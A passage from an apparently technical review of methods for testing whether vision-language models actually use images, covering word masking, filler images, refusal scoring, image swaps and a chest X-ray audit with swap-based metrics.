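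Beňová and colleagues conclude that these models understand verbs better than earlier work suggested. In that work, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), who created SVO-Probes, showed a model pictures with captions and asked whether each pair matched. Some captions were correct, and others had a wrong word, such as the verb. The model accepted 93.8% of the matching pairs but rejected only 27.8% of the mismatched pairs, an average accuracy of 60.8%. Hendricks and Nematzadeh concluded that verbs were especially difficult.

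Beňová and colleagues repeated the matching test and report scores of 45 to 47%, below chance. These differ from the earlier figure mostly because of how the scores were averaged. The researchers counted every pair equally, and about two thirds of the pairs don't match, so a model that accepts nearly everything gets a low score. Giving matching and non-matching pairs equal weight, as in the earlier figure, produces scores of 57 to 59%. The averaging also explains why removing the whole picture raised three of the four models' scores, a result the researchers call striking. ViLBERT's score rose from 46.3% to 65.2% because it now rejected almost everything. With equal weights, all four models score lower without the picture, at about 52 to 54%.

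The two methods also require different abilities. In a matching test, the model must notice one wrong word in an otherwise suitable caption, although its training used randomly chosen captions that are usually wrong in obvious ways. Guided masking is closer to the models' training and doesn't require them to spot a wrong word. It is also more lenient, because "walking" and "running" can both be among the top five predictions. A model can therefore do well at guided masking without being able to tell from the picture whether someone is walking or running, so the higher scores don't refute the conclusion from matching tests.

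### Missing and ambiguous text in generative VLMs

Generative VLMs have learned from far more text than these earlier models, so complete text may leave even less for an image to add. *ImgMT* (2026) tested four of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on translating text taken from images such as infographics. The models received the text with the full image, with an image of the text alone, or with no image. None of the four scored best with the full image, and for three of them, scores on a measure of character overlap differed by less than half a point across the three conditions. The paper acknowledges that either the text was already clear or the models were not reliably using the image to resolve ambiguities.

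*When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by sorting sentences according to how much the text reveals. In "He sat on the bank of the river", the rest of the sentence settles the meaning of the ambiguous word "bank". "He is holding a bat" leaves open whether the bat is an animal or sports equipment. Language models and human reviewers classified the sentences, and a separate image-and-text model checked that the picture could settle the meaning where the text didn't. Qwen3.5-9B then translated 344 test sentences into Chinese with and without their pictures. The table gives its scores on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality.

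| What the text leaves open | Sentences | Without picture | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ambiguous | 104 | 89.19 | 89.51 |
| An ambiguous word, settled by the text | 78 | 87.31 | 87.45 |
| An ambiguous word, settled only by the picture | 162 | 82.79 | 86.85 |

The picture added 4.1 points where the meaning depended on it and at most 0.3 elsewhere. For example, the model translated "dummies" in "The dummies need to be cleaned" as the Chinese word for mannequins without the picture and as the word for babies' dummies with it. Most ordinary captions can be translated from the text alone, so an average over them would have largely hidden the model's ability to use the picture.

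Wang and colleagues also trained a small text-only network to predict whether a sentence would need the picture, and it was right 86% of the time. Using the picture only for the 46% of sentences it selected preserved about 84% of the overall gain in COMET. A rule that looked for ambiguous words did much worse. It selected 69% of the sentences whose meaning was clear from the text, but only 48% of those that needed the picture.

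This is good evidence that at least one generative VLM uses the image when the text leaves the meaning open. But it doesn't test word removal, because the three groups contain different sentences, which may differ in other ways. The selection also favoured pictures that clearly settled the meaning. Rewording questions so that they reveal less, as in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, is closer to removing words, but the new questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to vision.

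The evidence that images help more as words disappear comes from older translation systems, and the detailed comparisons of objects, verbs and stop-words come from vision-and-language BERTs. Some developers now use word removal to train multimodal language models. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2026) describes two such methods for caption translation. One drops random words from the English sentence so that the model has to use the image to translate it well, and the other trains the model to recover masked words. To test whether images help existing models more as words disappear, researchers would instead leave the model unchanged, remove words only from its input, and compare its performance with and without the image after each removal.

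## What to put in place of a removed image

An experimenter who hides a word from a vision-and-language BERT can replace it with the mask symbol, which appeared throughout the model's training. Generative VLMs usually have no equivalent for a missing image, so the experimenter has to send some other input or leave the image out. This choice can reverse the conclusion. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose a driving action from a picture of the road. When a grey rectangle replaced the road, SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action as before on 90% of frames. With no image, it did so on only 10%. The grey-rectangle test suggests that SmolVLM hardly uses the image, while the no-image test suggests that it depends on the image heavily. The paper explains that having an image at all matters far more to this model than what the image shows.

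### What each replacement does

| Replacement | What the model receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average features | Typical values in every image position | No real picture has the same contents everywhere |
| Zeros | Image positions with nothing in them | Zero is also a value, and the model may react to it |
| Grey or black fill | A valid picture of a blank surface | "No" becomes a reasonable answer to many questions |
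| Blur | Colours, layout and large shapes | The model may still recognise the content |
| Random noise | A valid picture with a strong texture | It looks like no ordinary photograph |
| Unrelated photograph | An ordinary picture | It may support an answer of its own |
| No image | The question alone | The model may refuse, or answer in a different style |

A black picture can bias models toward different answers. Most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested answered No when asked whether an object was in a black picture. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. With a black picture, its accuracy was at chance level, but it often chose "supports" and described visual evidence that didn't exist. The score with a black picture therefore depends on how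 often each answer is correct in the test set.

Blur and noise can remove an image in steps. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) combined each of six blur levels (radius 0 to 32 pixels) with each of six levels of damage to an accompanying text. The experimenters damaged the text by replacing words, and each level kept the previous level's replacements and added more, so levels differed only in the additional replacements. A series like this shows whether a model's answers change gradually or only when almost nothing of the input is left.

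Partial removal leaves usable information, however. Lan and colleagues mixed each image *I* with noise *N* according to a proportion *p*:

altered image = (1 − p) × I + p × N

At *p* = 0.75, the original photograph is still present at a quarter of its contrast. A model that answers correctly may be using it, so this condition can't substitute for removing the image.

### When the input itself is strange

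A filler can lower a score simply because it makes the input *out-of-distribution* (unlike the model's training data). Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before it came up for generative VLMs.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) tests methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. Its procedure, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new classifier on the altered images. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the holes confuse the classifier. The new classifier was trained on images with holes, so a drop in its accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels held useful information. By this test, many popular ranking methods were no better than a random ranking.

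Retraining has its own problems. The new classifier may use information that the original ignored, so its results may not apply to the original. Hooker and colleagues point out that if several parts of the image carry the same information, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also notes that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, for example if they trace the outline of a dog. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the method also has a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps.

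Retraining a VLM without images would show how well such a model can do from text, much as a text-only control does, but not how much the existing model uses its images.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to avoid retraining. They compared two kinds of image classifier. A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill any removed area with other pixel values. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token. The experimenter can drop a patch's token before the tokens exchange information, without replacing it.

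Black patches shifted the predictions of the convolutional network, ResNet-50, towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its prediction often changed even when the experimenters removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The vision transformer, with the corresponding tokens dropped, usually gave the same prediction or a related one. Jain and colleagues call the distortion caused by the filler *missingness bias*.

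Filling the image with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black. Blur reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly tell what a fully blurred image showed. They also tried eight fill colours with LIME, a method that hides parts of an image to find out which ones matter. For ResNet-50, the lists of important parts from two different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would.

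Both the architecture and the replacement contributed to the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues gave the transformer black patches instead of dropping the tokens, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens. Training with half the patches missing greatly changed how ResNet-50 reacted to removal but hardly changed how the transformer reacted. They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and found that predictions about other objects changed less for the transformer. Some change is legitimate, since a person may help a model recognise a tennis racket, but the test is a useful check for side effects of region ablation.

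These results are only partly reassuring for VLMs. Many VLMs use vision transformers as encoders, so a black patch may harm them less than it harms a convolutional network. But the classifiers only had to choose from a list of classes, while a VLM also contains a language model that has learned to answer with an image in its input. Many tests on VLMs also drop tokens only after the encoder has mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens can still carry information from the removed patches.

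### Comparisons in vision-language models

As CLIP-BERT and Qwen3.5-397B showed, a filler can lower a score below what the model achieves with no image.

The driving study also compared replacements on five larger models. The table shows the share of 144 frames on which each model chose the same action as with the original image. The first column of figures comes from showing the identical image again.

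| Model | Same image | Image of another scene | Blank image | Noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 33% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cosmos3-SR-33B | 88% | 48% | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59% | 42% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 21% | 21% | 23% | 19% | 17% |

All three ways of removing the road changed every one of MiniCPM-V-4.5's actions, but an image of another scene changed only about 1% of them. The model may do one thing whenever it receives a road and something else when it doesn't, mostly regardless of the details. Agreement between several fillers therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the content of the image.

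Kimi K3 chose the same action only 21% of the time when it received the identical image twice (first column). Its actions changed no more often when the image was removed, so those changes don't show whether it uses the image.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared noise with plain black and plain white images when testing Qwen3-VL-4B's internal activity. The experimenters replaced the real image with one of these fillers, then restored the activity at the model's text positions from a run with the real image. On questions about relations and locations, the share of correct answers recovered differed by less than one percentage point between fillers. On recognition questions, it was 92% with black or white and 82% with noise. The paper calls the result robust, which is fair for its main conclusion, but noise more than doubled the share of failures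 on recognition questions.

In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating the effect of losing information from the effect of having no image. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,500 questions about photographs. In one condition, they replaced the photograph with a detailed written description. In another, they used an image generator to turn that description back into a picture, then gave LLaVA the picture without the description. The last column gives the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

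| What LLaVA received with the question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.09 |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.25 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.15 |

The generator never had the original photograph, so anything its picture got right must have come from the description or from a guess about typical details. With that picture, LLaVA still regained 12 of the 16 points it had lost. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the form of the input, because LLaVA makes better use of a picture than of a long description. Correct guesses by the generator could account for some of the recovery.

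Arbitrary fillers did not have this benefit. Kim and colleagues filled LLaVA's image positions with zeros, the repeated embedding of a space or line break, or random vectors. They also tried all-black and all-white pictures. Most of these made a negligible difference compared with sending no image, and some lowered both accuracy and calibration. Having something in the image positions isn't enough for LLaVA, whereas SmolVLM behaved almost normally with a grey rectangle, so no filler is neutral for every model.

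The same study found that a VLM without an image behaves differently from the language model inside it. On exam questions that need no image, LLaVA got 39.8% right, while Vicuna, the language model it was built on, got 53.9%. The gap was much smaller between Qwen2.5-VL-7B (81.0%) and a text-only Qwen2.5 model (83.4%). Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing image, but when they gave LLaVA generated pictures meant to help with the questions, its accuracy rose only to 40.1%. Training on images may instead have changed how the language model handles text. Either way, Vicuna's score is a poor estimate of what LLaVA can do from the text alone.

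The researchers also developed a stand-in for the image, a small network that produces image-like vectors from the question. On 2,017 science questions with pictures, LLaVA scored 54.5% with the real pictures, 48.6% without them and 56.8% with the stand-in. The network had been trained to make right answers more probable on 2,000 exam questions, so it may have improved LLaVA's handling of multiple-choice questions generally. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the pictures were useless. The network is useful in practice, but this training makes it unsuitable as a neutral replacement for the image.

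### Telling the model that the image is missing

Leaving the image out avoids the need for a filler, but it makes the wording of the prompt matter more. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23, higher in guess mode for 5, and tied for 2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

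Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has at least two "operating regimes". They suggest that in guess mode it cautiously picks the most likely answer from the text. In mirage mode it behaves as if there were an image and constructs a plausible account of it, which lets it use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction changed how the model answers. Besides revealing that the image was missing, it included a request for a "best guess" and the direction "write your reason for the chosen answer". A model that has to justify its choice may choose an option that is easy to defend from the question, even if a less obvious pattern favours another. A model told it can guess may also reason less carefully. The rest of the prompt still told GPT-5.1 to answer from the image, which conflicted with the new instruction. Any of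 these could lower accuracy without the model having a separate way of processing the question.

Ahmed and colleagues found that instructions can strongly affect whether a model answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B black or wrong images with the standard prompt, 45% of its responses were mirages. An instruction to answer directly raised this to 90%, and an instruction to decline when the image didn't support an answer lowered it to 7%. With the second instruction, the model also failed to answer 38% of questions about valid images. These results support the simpler explanation only indirectly, because they measured mirages rather than accuracy and used a different model.

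Two tests could help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could tell the model that the image is missing without asking for a guess or a reason. If accuracy stayed at the mirage-mode level, the requests for a guess and a reason would be the likely cause of the drop. The experimenter could also make those requests when the image is present. If accuracy fell then too, the style of answering would explain at least part of the effect. Until someone runs such tests, the comparison is good evidence that wording matters but weak evidence for two regimes.

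Asadi and colleagues argue more convincingly that guess mode can underestimate how much a benchmark's text reveals about the answers. However the prompt is worded, a model without the image can only use the text and what it learned in training, so a lower score under one prompt doesn't show that the text contains less information. Developers who use guess mode to filter out questions that don't need an image may therefore leave many of them in.

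### Refusals and empty answers

When an image is missing, the best reply is often that the question can't be answered. Most benchmarks don't allow for this reply, and how an experimenter counts it can decide the result. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly with their images. Without them, it declines 60 questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right, compared with 36 of those 40 when it had the images. Its accuracy falls by 46 percentage points if the declined questions count as wrong, but by 30 if they are excluded from both conditions.

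| How the declined questions count | Accuracy without images | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 24% | 34% |
| As random guesses, a quarter of them right | 39% | 56% |
| Left out of both conditions | 60% | 67% |
| Left out of the no-image condition only | 60% | 86% |

Counting declined questions as wrong makes a cautious model look very dependent on the image. Leaving them out removes this effect but keeps only the questions the model answered, which are probably the easiest to answer from the text. The last row is the least defensible because it compares accuracy on 40 selected questions with accuracy on all 100.

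Ahmed and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images and to 38% with them. If every other reply had been right, counting the empty ones as wrong would have lowered its accuracy from 62% with images to 21% without, with no change in the quality of its answers. Only 805 questions remained after excluding those with an empty reply in either condition. Ahmed and colleagues had also limited the length of the output, which cut off long answers, so an empty reply wasn't necessarily a refusal. They sensibly recorded answers, refusals and empty replies separately.

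The choice also affected the wider analysis, in which models tended to gain less from images in the subject areas where they most often answered without an image. The correlation was −0.41 in the main analysis, −0.52 when empty replies counted as wrong in the accuracy gain, and −0.69 without GPT-5.5.

Recognising a refusal can be difficult. Ahmed and colleagues compared their automated judge, which was given a caption of the image, with one that followed the Mirage study and was given only the reply. The judge with captions found that the model had pointed out the problem in 190 replies about a wrong image from the right field, but the judge without captions classified 134 of these as mirages. In a sample of 420 replies with human labels, about 60% of the mirage verdicts were right with captions and 48% without. Both judges missed few real mirages, so their wrong verdicts suggest that the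 published mirage rates are probably too high.

The mirage rate also depends on the kind of invalid image. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of images from another field. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a model can avoid a mirage by describing the wrong image, but a black image has nothing to describe. After training on only valid and black images, the model always declined to answer about black images but produced mirages for 92% of wrong images of either kind, so a test with black images alone would have made the problem look solved.

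Refusals also complicate tests with blur. A version of the model that had learned to decline refused to answer on 22% of valid images when they were clear and 75% when they were blurred. Lower accuracy on blurred images could therefore reflect more frequent refusals as much as an inability to recognise what was still visible.

### Matching the replacement to the question

To measure how well a model can answer from the text alone, an experimenter should leave the image out and try several prompt wordings, including one that doesn't mention the missing image. The best score is a lower bound on what the model can do from the text if the experimenter confirms it on new questions, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The prompts should also require an answer, because a model may refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

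A test of whether a model detects missing evidence should instead allow the model to decline to answer, and should include wrong images as well as blank or missing ones. It also needs a matching set of valid images, because otherwise a model that declines every question would get a perfect score.

To measure how much a trained model relies on the image, replacing it with average features or a blank picture keeps the input closer to its usual form than leaving the image out. A drop in performance that appears with only one filler may be caused by that filler, so it is better to use at least two of different kinds and report all the results. Repeating the test with the original image shows how much the output varies by chance.

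Removing a region of an image should not leave a hole that distracts the model. If the model supports it, the experimenter can drop the region's patches before the encoder mixes them. Otherwise, the experimenter can fill the region with a realistic background. Graded blur is better for measuring how much detail a prediction requires, as long as the experimenter counts refusals at each blur level.

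None of these replacements can show that the answer follows what the picture contains. Using another ordinary photograph may not show this either, because the same answer could be right for both pictures. For example, two different roads can call for the same driving action. Swapping in a picture that has a different correct answer avoids this problem.

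## Swapping the image for one with a different answer

When an experimenter swaps in an image with a different correct answer, the question stays the same, and so does the influence of its wording on the model's answer. If the model regularly switches to the new image's correct answer, something in that image must be causing the change. Lotfinia and colleagues argue that removing the image can't provide this evidence, because the score then depends largely on the model's default answer. Researchers who rely on removal, such as Asadi and colleagues, mostly want to know how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone, and removal suits that purpose. The dispute is about whether removal can also show that a model uses the image when it has one.

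### Shuffling images among questions

Elliott (2018) used a simple image swap to test translation systems, shuffling photographs among captions. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) turned the idea into a general measure in *Perceptual Score*. They left the trained model unchanged, gave each question the image from a randomly chosen test example, and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy with the right image. They preferred shuffling because it doesn't require the experimenter to choose settings, such as a fill colour.

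The table shows their results for LXMERT on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs.

| Type of question | Right image | Random image | Drop | Adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 85.3% | 64.6% | 20.7 points | 41% |
| Number | 52.7% | 14.6% | 38.2 points | 47% |
| Other | 60.9% | 16.8% | 44.1 points | 46% |

The drop for yes-or-no questions looks small, but a random image often has the same correct answer as the original. If half the answers are Yes, even a model that follows every image perfectly gets about half the questions right after the shuffle. Gat and colleagues therefore also divided the drop by the gap between 100% and the score for always giving the most common answer (last column). They concluded that models mostly ignore the image on yes-or-no questions. LXMERT's adjusted figures don't support this, since they are similar for all three types. The conclusion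 fits another model, LMH, better. Its adjusted drop was 19% on yes-or-no questions and 42% on "other" questions.

Shuffling the images was most revealing for CSS, at the time the most accurate model on VQA-CP, a test set whose usual answers differ from those in training. CSS answered 83.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with the proper images and 82.5% with random ones. It answered Yes to 99% of questions beginning with "do" and No to 99% of those beginning with "is a", which matched the answers in the test set almost perfectly.

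CSS adds training examples in which important objects or words are hidden and the answers are changed. This also changes how often each answer appears in training, and Gat and colleagues suspected that this explained CSS's success. They trained LMH on the new mix of answers without altering any images or questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to the 57.9% for CSS.

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, pointed out that a random shuffle combines two opposite effects. A replacement from an example with the same correct answer tends to support the original answer, while one from an example with a different answer tends to contradict it. These effects partly cancel out in the average, so the paper proposed scoring them separately.

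A random photograph may also not fit the question. If the question is about the colour of a banana and the new photograph shows an empty street, no answer is correct. Chest X-rays largely avoid this problem, because a question about pneumonia fits any of them.

### The chest X-ray audit

Lotfinia and colleagues based their audit on the two kinds of swap. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from 1,608 patients. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a finding is present, for example "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately. They calculated the swap rates from only the first group, because a sentence has no opposite label.

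Five of the eight open-weight systems are multimodal, and two are text-only controls. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, and it receives no text.

For each question about a finding, the researchers replaced the X-ray in two ways. In the *same-label swap*, the new X-ray comes from another patient with the same label for that finding. If the original patient has pneumonia, so does the new one. In the *opposite-label swap*, the new patient doesn't have it. The researchers then calculated three rates from the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray:

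- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the share of these correct answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is the difference between the shares that change after the two swaps:

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap. It also changed 25.7% after the same-label swap, even though the right answer stayed the same. Its SSP is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7. Without the same-label figure, an experimenter might think the model was responding to the finding when it was only reacting to a different picture.

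A model that always answers Yes gives the same answer after either swap, so it has a UAR of 100, an OFR of 0 and an SSP of 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. A model that answers at random also has an SSP of about zero, because its answers change equally often after both swaps.

SSP also measures accuracy on the new X-rays. Qwen3-VL was right on 74.3% of the same-label replacements and 48.4% of the opposite-label ones, an average of 61.35%. That is 11.35 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and doubling this gives its SSP of 22.7. A low SSP can therefore mean that a system makes little use of the X-ray, or that it uses the X-ray but often misreads it.

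### Three kinds of behaviour

The researchers fixed their classification rule before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if its SSP is reliably above zero, and "ignores the image" if it never changes a correct answer after either swap. They call any other system "unstable".

They applied the same rule to 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital (the CheXpert collection), and every system got the same classification as before. The table leaves out the text-only controls. The OFRs for the main set combine the published figures for women and men.

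| System | Main set: OFR | CheXpert: UAR | CheXpert: OFR | CheXpert: SSP | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 59.5 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 51.5 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 75.6 | 59.6 | 34.7 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 79.3 | 51.4 | 30.8 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 26.3 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 92.1 | 8.7 | 0.8 | Unstable |
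| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |

Mistral-Small-4 shows why both swaps are necessary. On the main set, it changed 15.0% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap, so the X-ray clearly affected its output. But it changed almost as many after a same-label swap, and its SSP was only 1.4 (95% interval −1.0 to 3.9), so whether the finding was present had little or no effect on its answers.

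When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four systems that use the image repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. RAD-DINO is evidence against attributing half of their success to language, because it receives no question text and yet repeated about 40% of its correct answers. Its training can still make it favour Yes or No for a given finding. Some of its unchanged answers may also be misreadings of the new X-ray, and the same may be true of the other three systems.

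The averages also hide large differences between findings. The four systems changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, three of the four changed only 2 to 6%. A system can therefore use the image for one finding and give the same answer nearly every time for another.

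### What removal alone would have suggested

Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers without any image, but fewer than half with random noise or the cat photograph. If the first figure were interpreted like a mirage score, it would mean that nearly two thirds of the model's success didn't require the X-ray. None of these results shows whether its answers change with the finding. Gemma-4 declined to answer without an image, so we can learn little from that test about how it uses an X-ray.

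Removing the image can also produce a plausible ranking for the wrong reason. With noise or the cat, LLaVA-Med kept all its correct answers, Mistral-Small-4 kept 87.1%, and the three multimodal systems that use the image kept far fewer. The swaps gave the same order. But Mistral-Small-4 kept so many because it already answered No to most X-rays. Of the 452 questions in which a radiologist had marked the finding, it answered Yes to only 25.

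Suppose a model answers Yes to every chest X-ray and No to every other picture. If the X-rays were replaced with noise, the model would answer No and lose all its correct answers, so a removal test would make it look completely dependent on them. After either swap, the image would still be a chest X-ray and the model would still answer Yes, so its SSP would be zero. The model uses the image to recognise an X-ray but gets no information from it about the patient.

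A drop in performance after the image is removed shows that the model responds to the presence of an image or to something in it. If performance also drops when the image is swapped for one with the opposite label, but drops much less when the new image has the same label, the model's answers depend on image content related to the label. Because the swap always supplies an X-ray, it can't show how well the model does from the text alone or whether it would detect that an image is missing.

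### Covering the finding

The swaps show whether answers follow the label, but not which part of the X-ray matters. To test that, Lotfinia and colleagues used region ablation on 452 questions whose correct answer is Yes and for which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. They blackened either the box or, to check whether any black rectangle would have the same effect, an equally large rectangle elsewhere.

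They tried two positions for the second rectangle. The first was the corner farthest from the finding, where an X-ray often has little useful content. The second was usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest, which is a stricter comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

| System | Finding covered | Far corner covered | Matching area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
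| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Covering the finding had a larger effect than covering either of the other areas for all four systems. But for Qwen3-VL, the difference from the matching area on the other side of the chest was only 4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8.0. An experimenter who had covered only the finding would have attributed the full 17.5% change rate to lost evidence, although covering the matching area had nearly the same effect. Some findings occur on both sides of the chest, so covering the matching area may have hidden evidence too.

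RAD-DINO had the highest SSP of the four but changed the fewest answers when the finding was out of view. It probably uses evidence outside the box, such as signs spread across the lungs.

The boxes were also imperfect. Two radiologists checked 120 of them. One judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other judged that only 47 did. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box, and the researchers covered only one at a time.

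Qwen3-VL gave its correct answers an average probability of 82% when covering the finding changed them and 94% when it didn't, so high confidence did not identify the answers that depended on the marked area. This is not surprising, since an answer closer to the decision threshold takes less to change.

### Radiologists and the same X-rays

Two radiologists answered the same kind of question about 200 X-rays, half of which had the finding. They got 86% and 82% right, while the systems scored between 50 and 73%. The radiologists had the advantage of higher-resolution images, at 512 by 512 pixels compared with 224 by 224 for the systems.

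Both radiologists also answered questions about the 100 positive cases with the finding covered. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers, and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal systems that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. Lotfinia and colleagues had told the radiologists to use their best judgement from the rest of the image if a rectangle hid the area they needed, so an unchanged answer could be a reasonable inference from what was still visible. Because the two radiologists differed so widely, it is hard to say how often a good reader should change an answer.

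The radiologists changed more of their answers when the boxes were accurate. One of them judged 50 of the 100 boxes to be accurate, and in those cases the two radiologists changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers. The three systems changed 18.9% to 35.9% of theirs, not much more than before. This suggests that the systems relied less on the finding's main location than the radiologist who changed 62.2%, though each radiologist's percentage is based on only 45 answers.

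The radiologists did not take part in the swaps, but their results on the original images can be compared with the systems' SSPs. Lotfinia and colleagues show that SSP equals the percentage of positive replacement X-rays a system gets right plus the percentage of negative ones, minus 100. The same calculation gives 86 + 86 − 100 = 72 for one radiologist and 90 + 74 − 100 = 64 for the other. The four systems that use the image had SSPs of 22.7 to 41.8 on the main set. The comparison is rough, because the images differ and SSP covers only questions that a system first got right, but it suggests that the systems could improve considerably.

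A second set of 80 cases gave a misleading result because the finding was present in all of them. LLaVA-Med said Yes to every question it answered and so got all of those right, while three radiologists scored between 59 and 81%.

### What a change of patient brings with it

An opposite-label swap changes the patient as well as the finding. The researchers matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding, so other diseases, medical devices and the way the X-ray was taken could differ. Suppose most patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, and a model answers Yes whenever it detects a drain. Swapping in an X-ray without a collapsed lung would usually remove the drain too, and the model would correctly change its answer to No. It would have a high SSP without being able to recognise a collapsed lung. SSP therefore shows that a system uses image content associated with the label,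 which may not be the finding itself.

The direction of the X-ray beam is one such difference. X-rays taken from the front are mostly made with portable machines and tend to show sicker patients than those taken from behind. Lotfinia and colleagues also calculated the swap rates using only questions where both replacements had the same view as the original. This rules out a change of view as the cause of a changed answer, but doesn't rule out the other differences. The flip rates also depended only moderately on the original view. The four systems that use the image changed 46 to 66% of their correct answers when the original X-ray was taken from behind, and 50 to 56% when taken from the front.

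Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing an X-ray so that only the finding changes, much as Lan and colleagues replaced single objects in photographs. This would separate the effect of a collapsed lung from that of the drain that accompanies it, provided that the editing leaves no visible trace.

Label errors also reduce the SSP of any system that reads X-rays better than chance, so they are more likely to hide image use than to create a false appearance of it. An automated program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and no one checked all of them against the X-rays. The two radiologists disagreed with 14% and 18% of the labels in the balanced set, though some of those disagreements were probably their own mistakes. If 10% of the replacement labels were wrong, a perfect reader would appear to change 90% of its answers after an opposite-label swap and 10% after a same-label swap,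 for an SSP of 80 instead of 100.

The yes-or-no format makes the swap easy to score, because a changed answer after an opposite-label swap is always correct. With four options, a model could change from one wrong answer to another, so the experimenter would have to check each new answer against the new image. The yes-or-no format also doesn't test report writing, the main clinical use of these systems, in which a model has to decide which findings to mention and describe their location and severity. A model that uses the X-ray to answer a question about pneumonia might still fill a report with standard phrases. To test this, an experimenter could swap the X-ray before the model writes the report and check which statements change.

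## How the choice of questions and the level of chance shape the result

If removing the images barely lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be the model or the questions. A model can answer without an image only if the text contains a useful clue and the model has learned to use it, so a no-image score depends on both. Asadi and colleagues mostly treat small drops as a fault of the benchmarks, whereas Marcus treats them as evidence that models don't understand images.

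In the Mirage study, the share of accuracy that remained without images varied more between benchmarks than between models. Some of this variation comes from chance rather than clues in the text, because a blind guess is right more often on the benchmarks that offer two possible answers than on those that offer five.

### Ways to answer without the image

The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without the image is to use *answer frequencies*. If the right answer to 70% of the questions that begin "Is there" is Yes, a model that always answers Yes gets 70% of them right. The position of the right option can also raise the score. Suppose a test asks how many sweets are in a jar and lists five numbers in increasing order, with the right one always in the middle. A model that always picks the third option scores 100% without the image.

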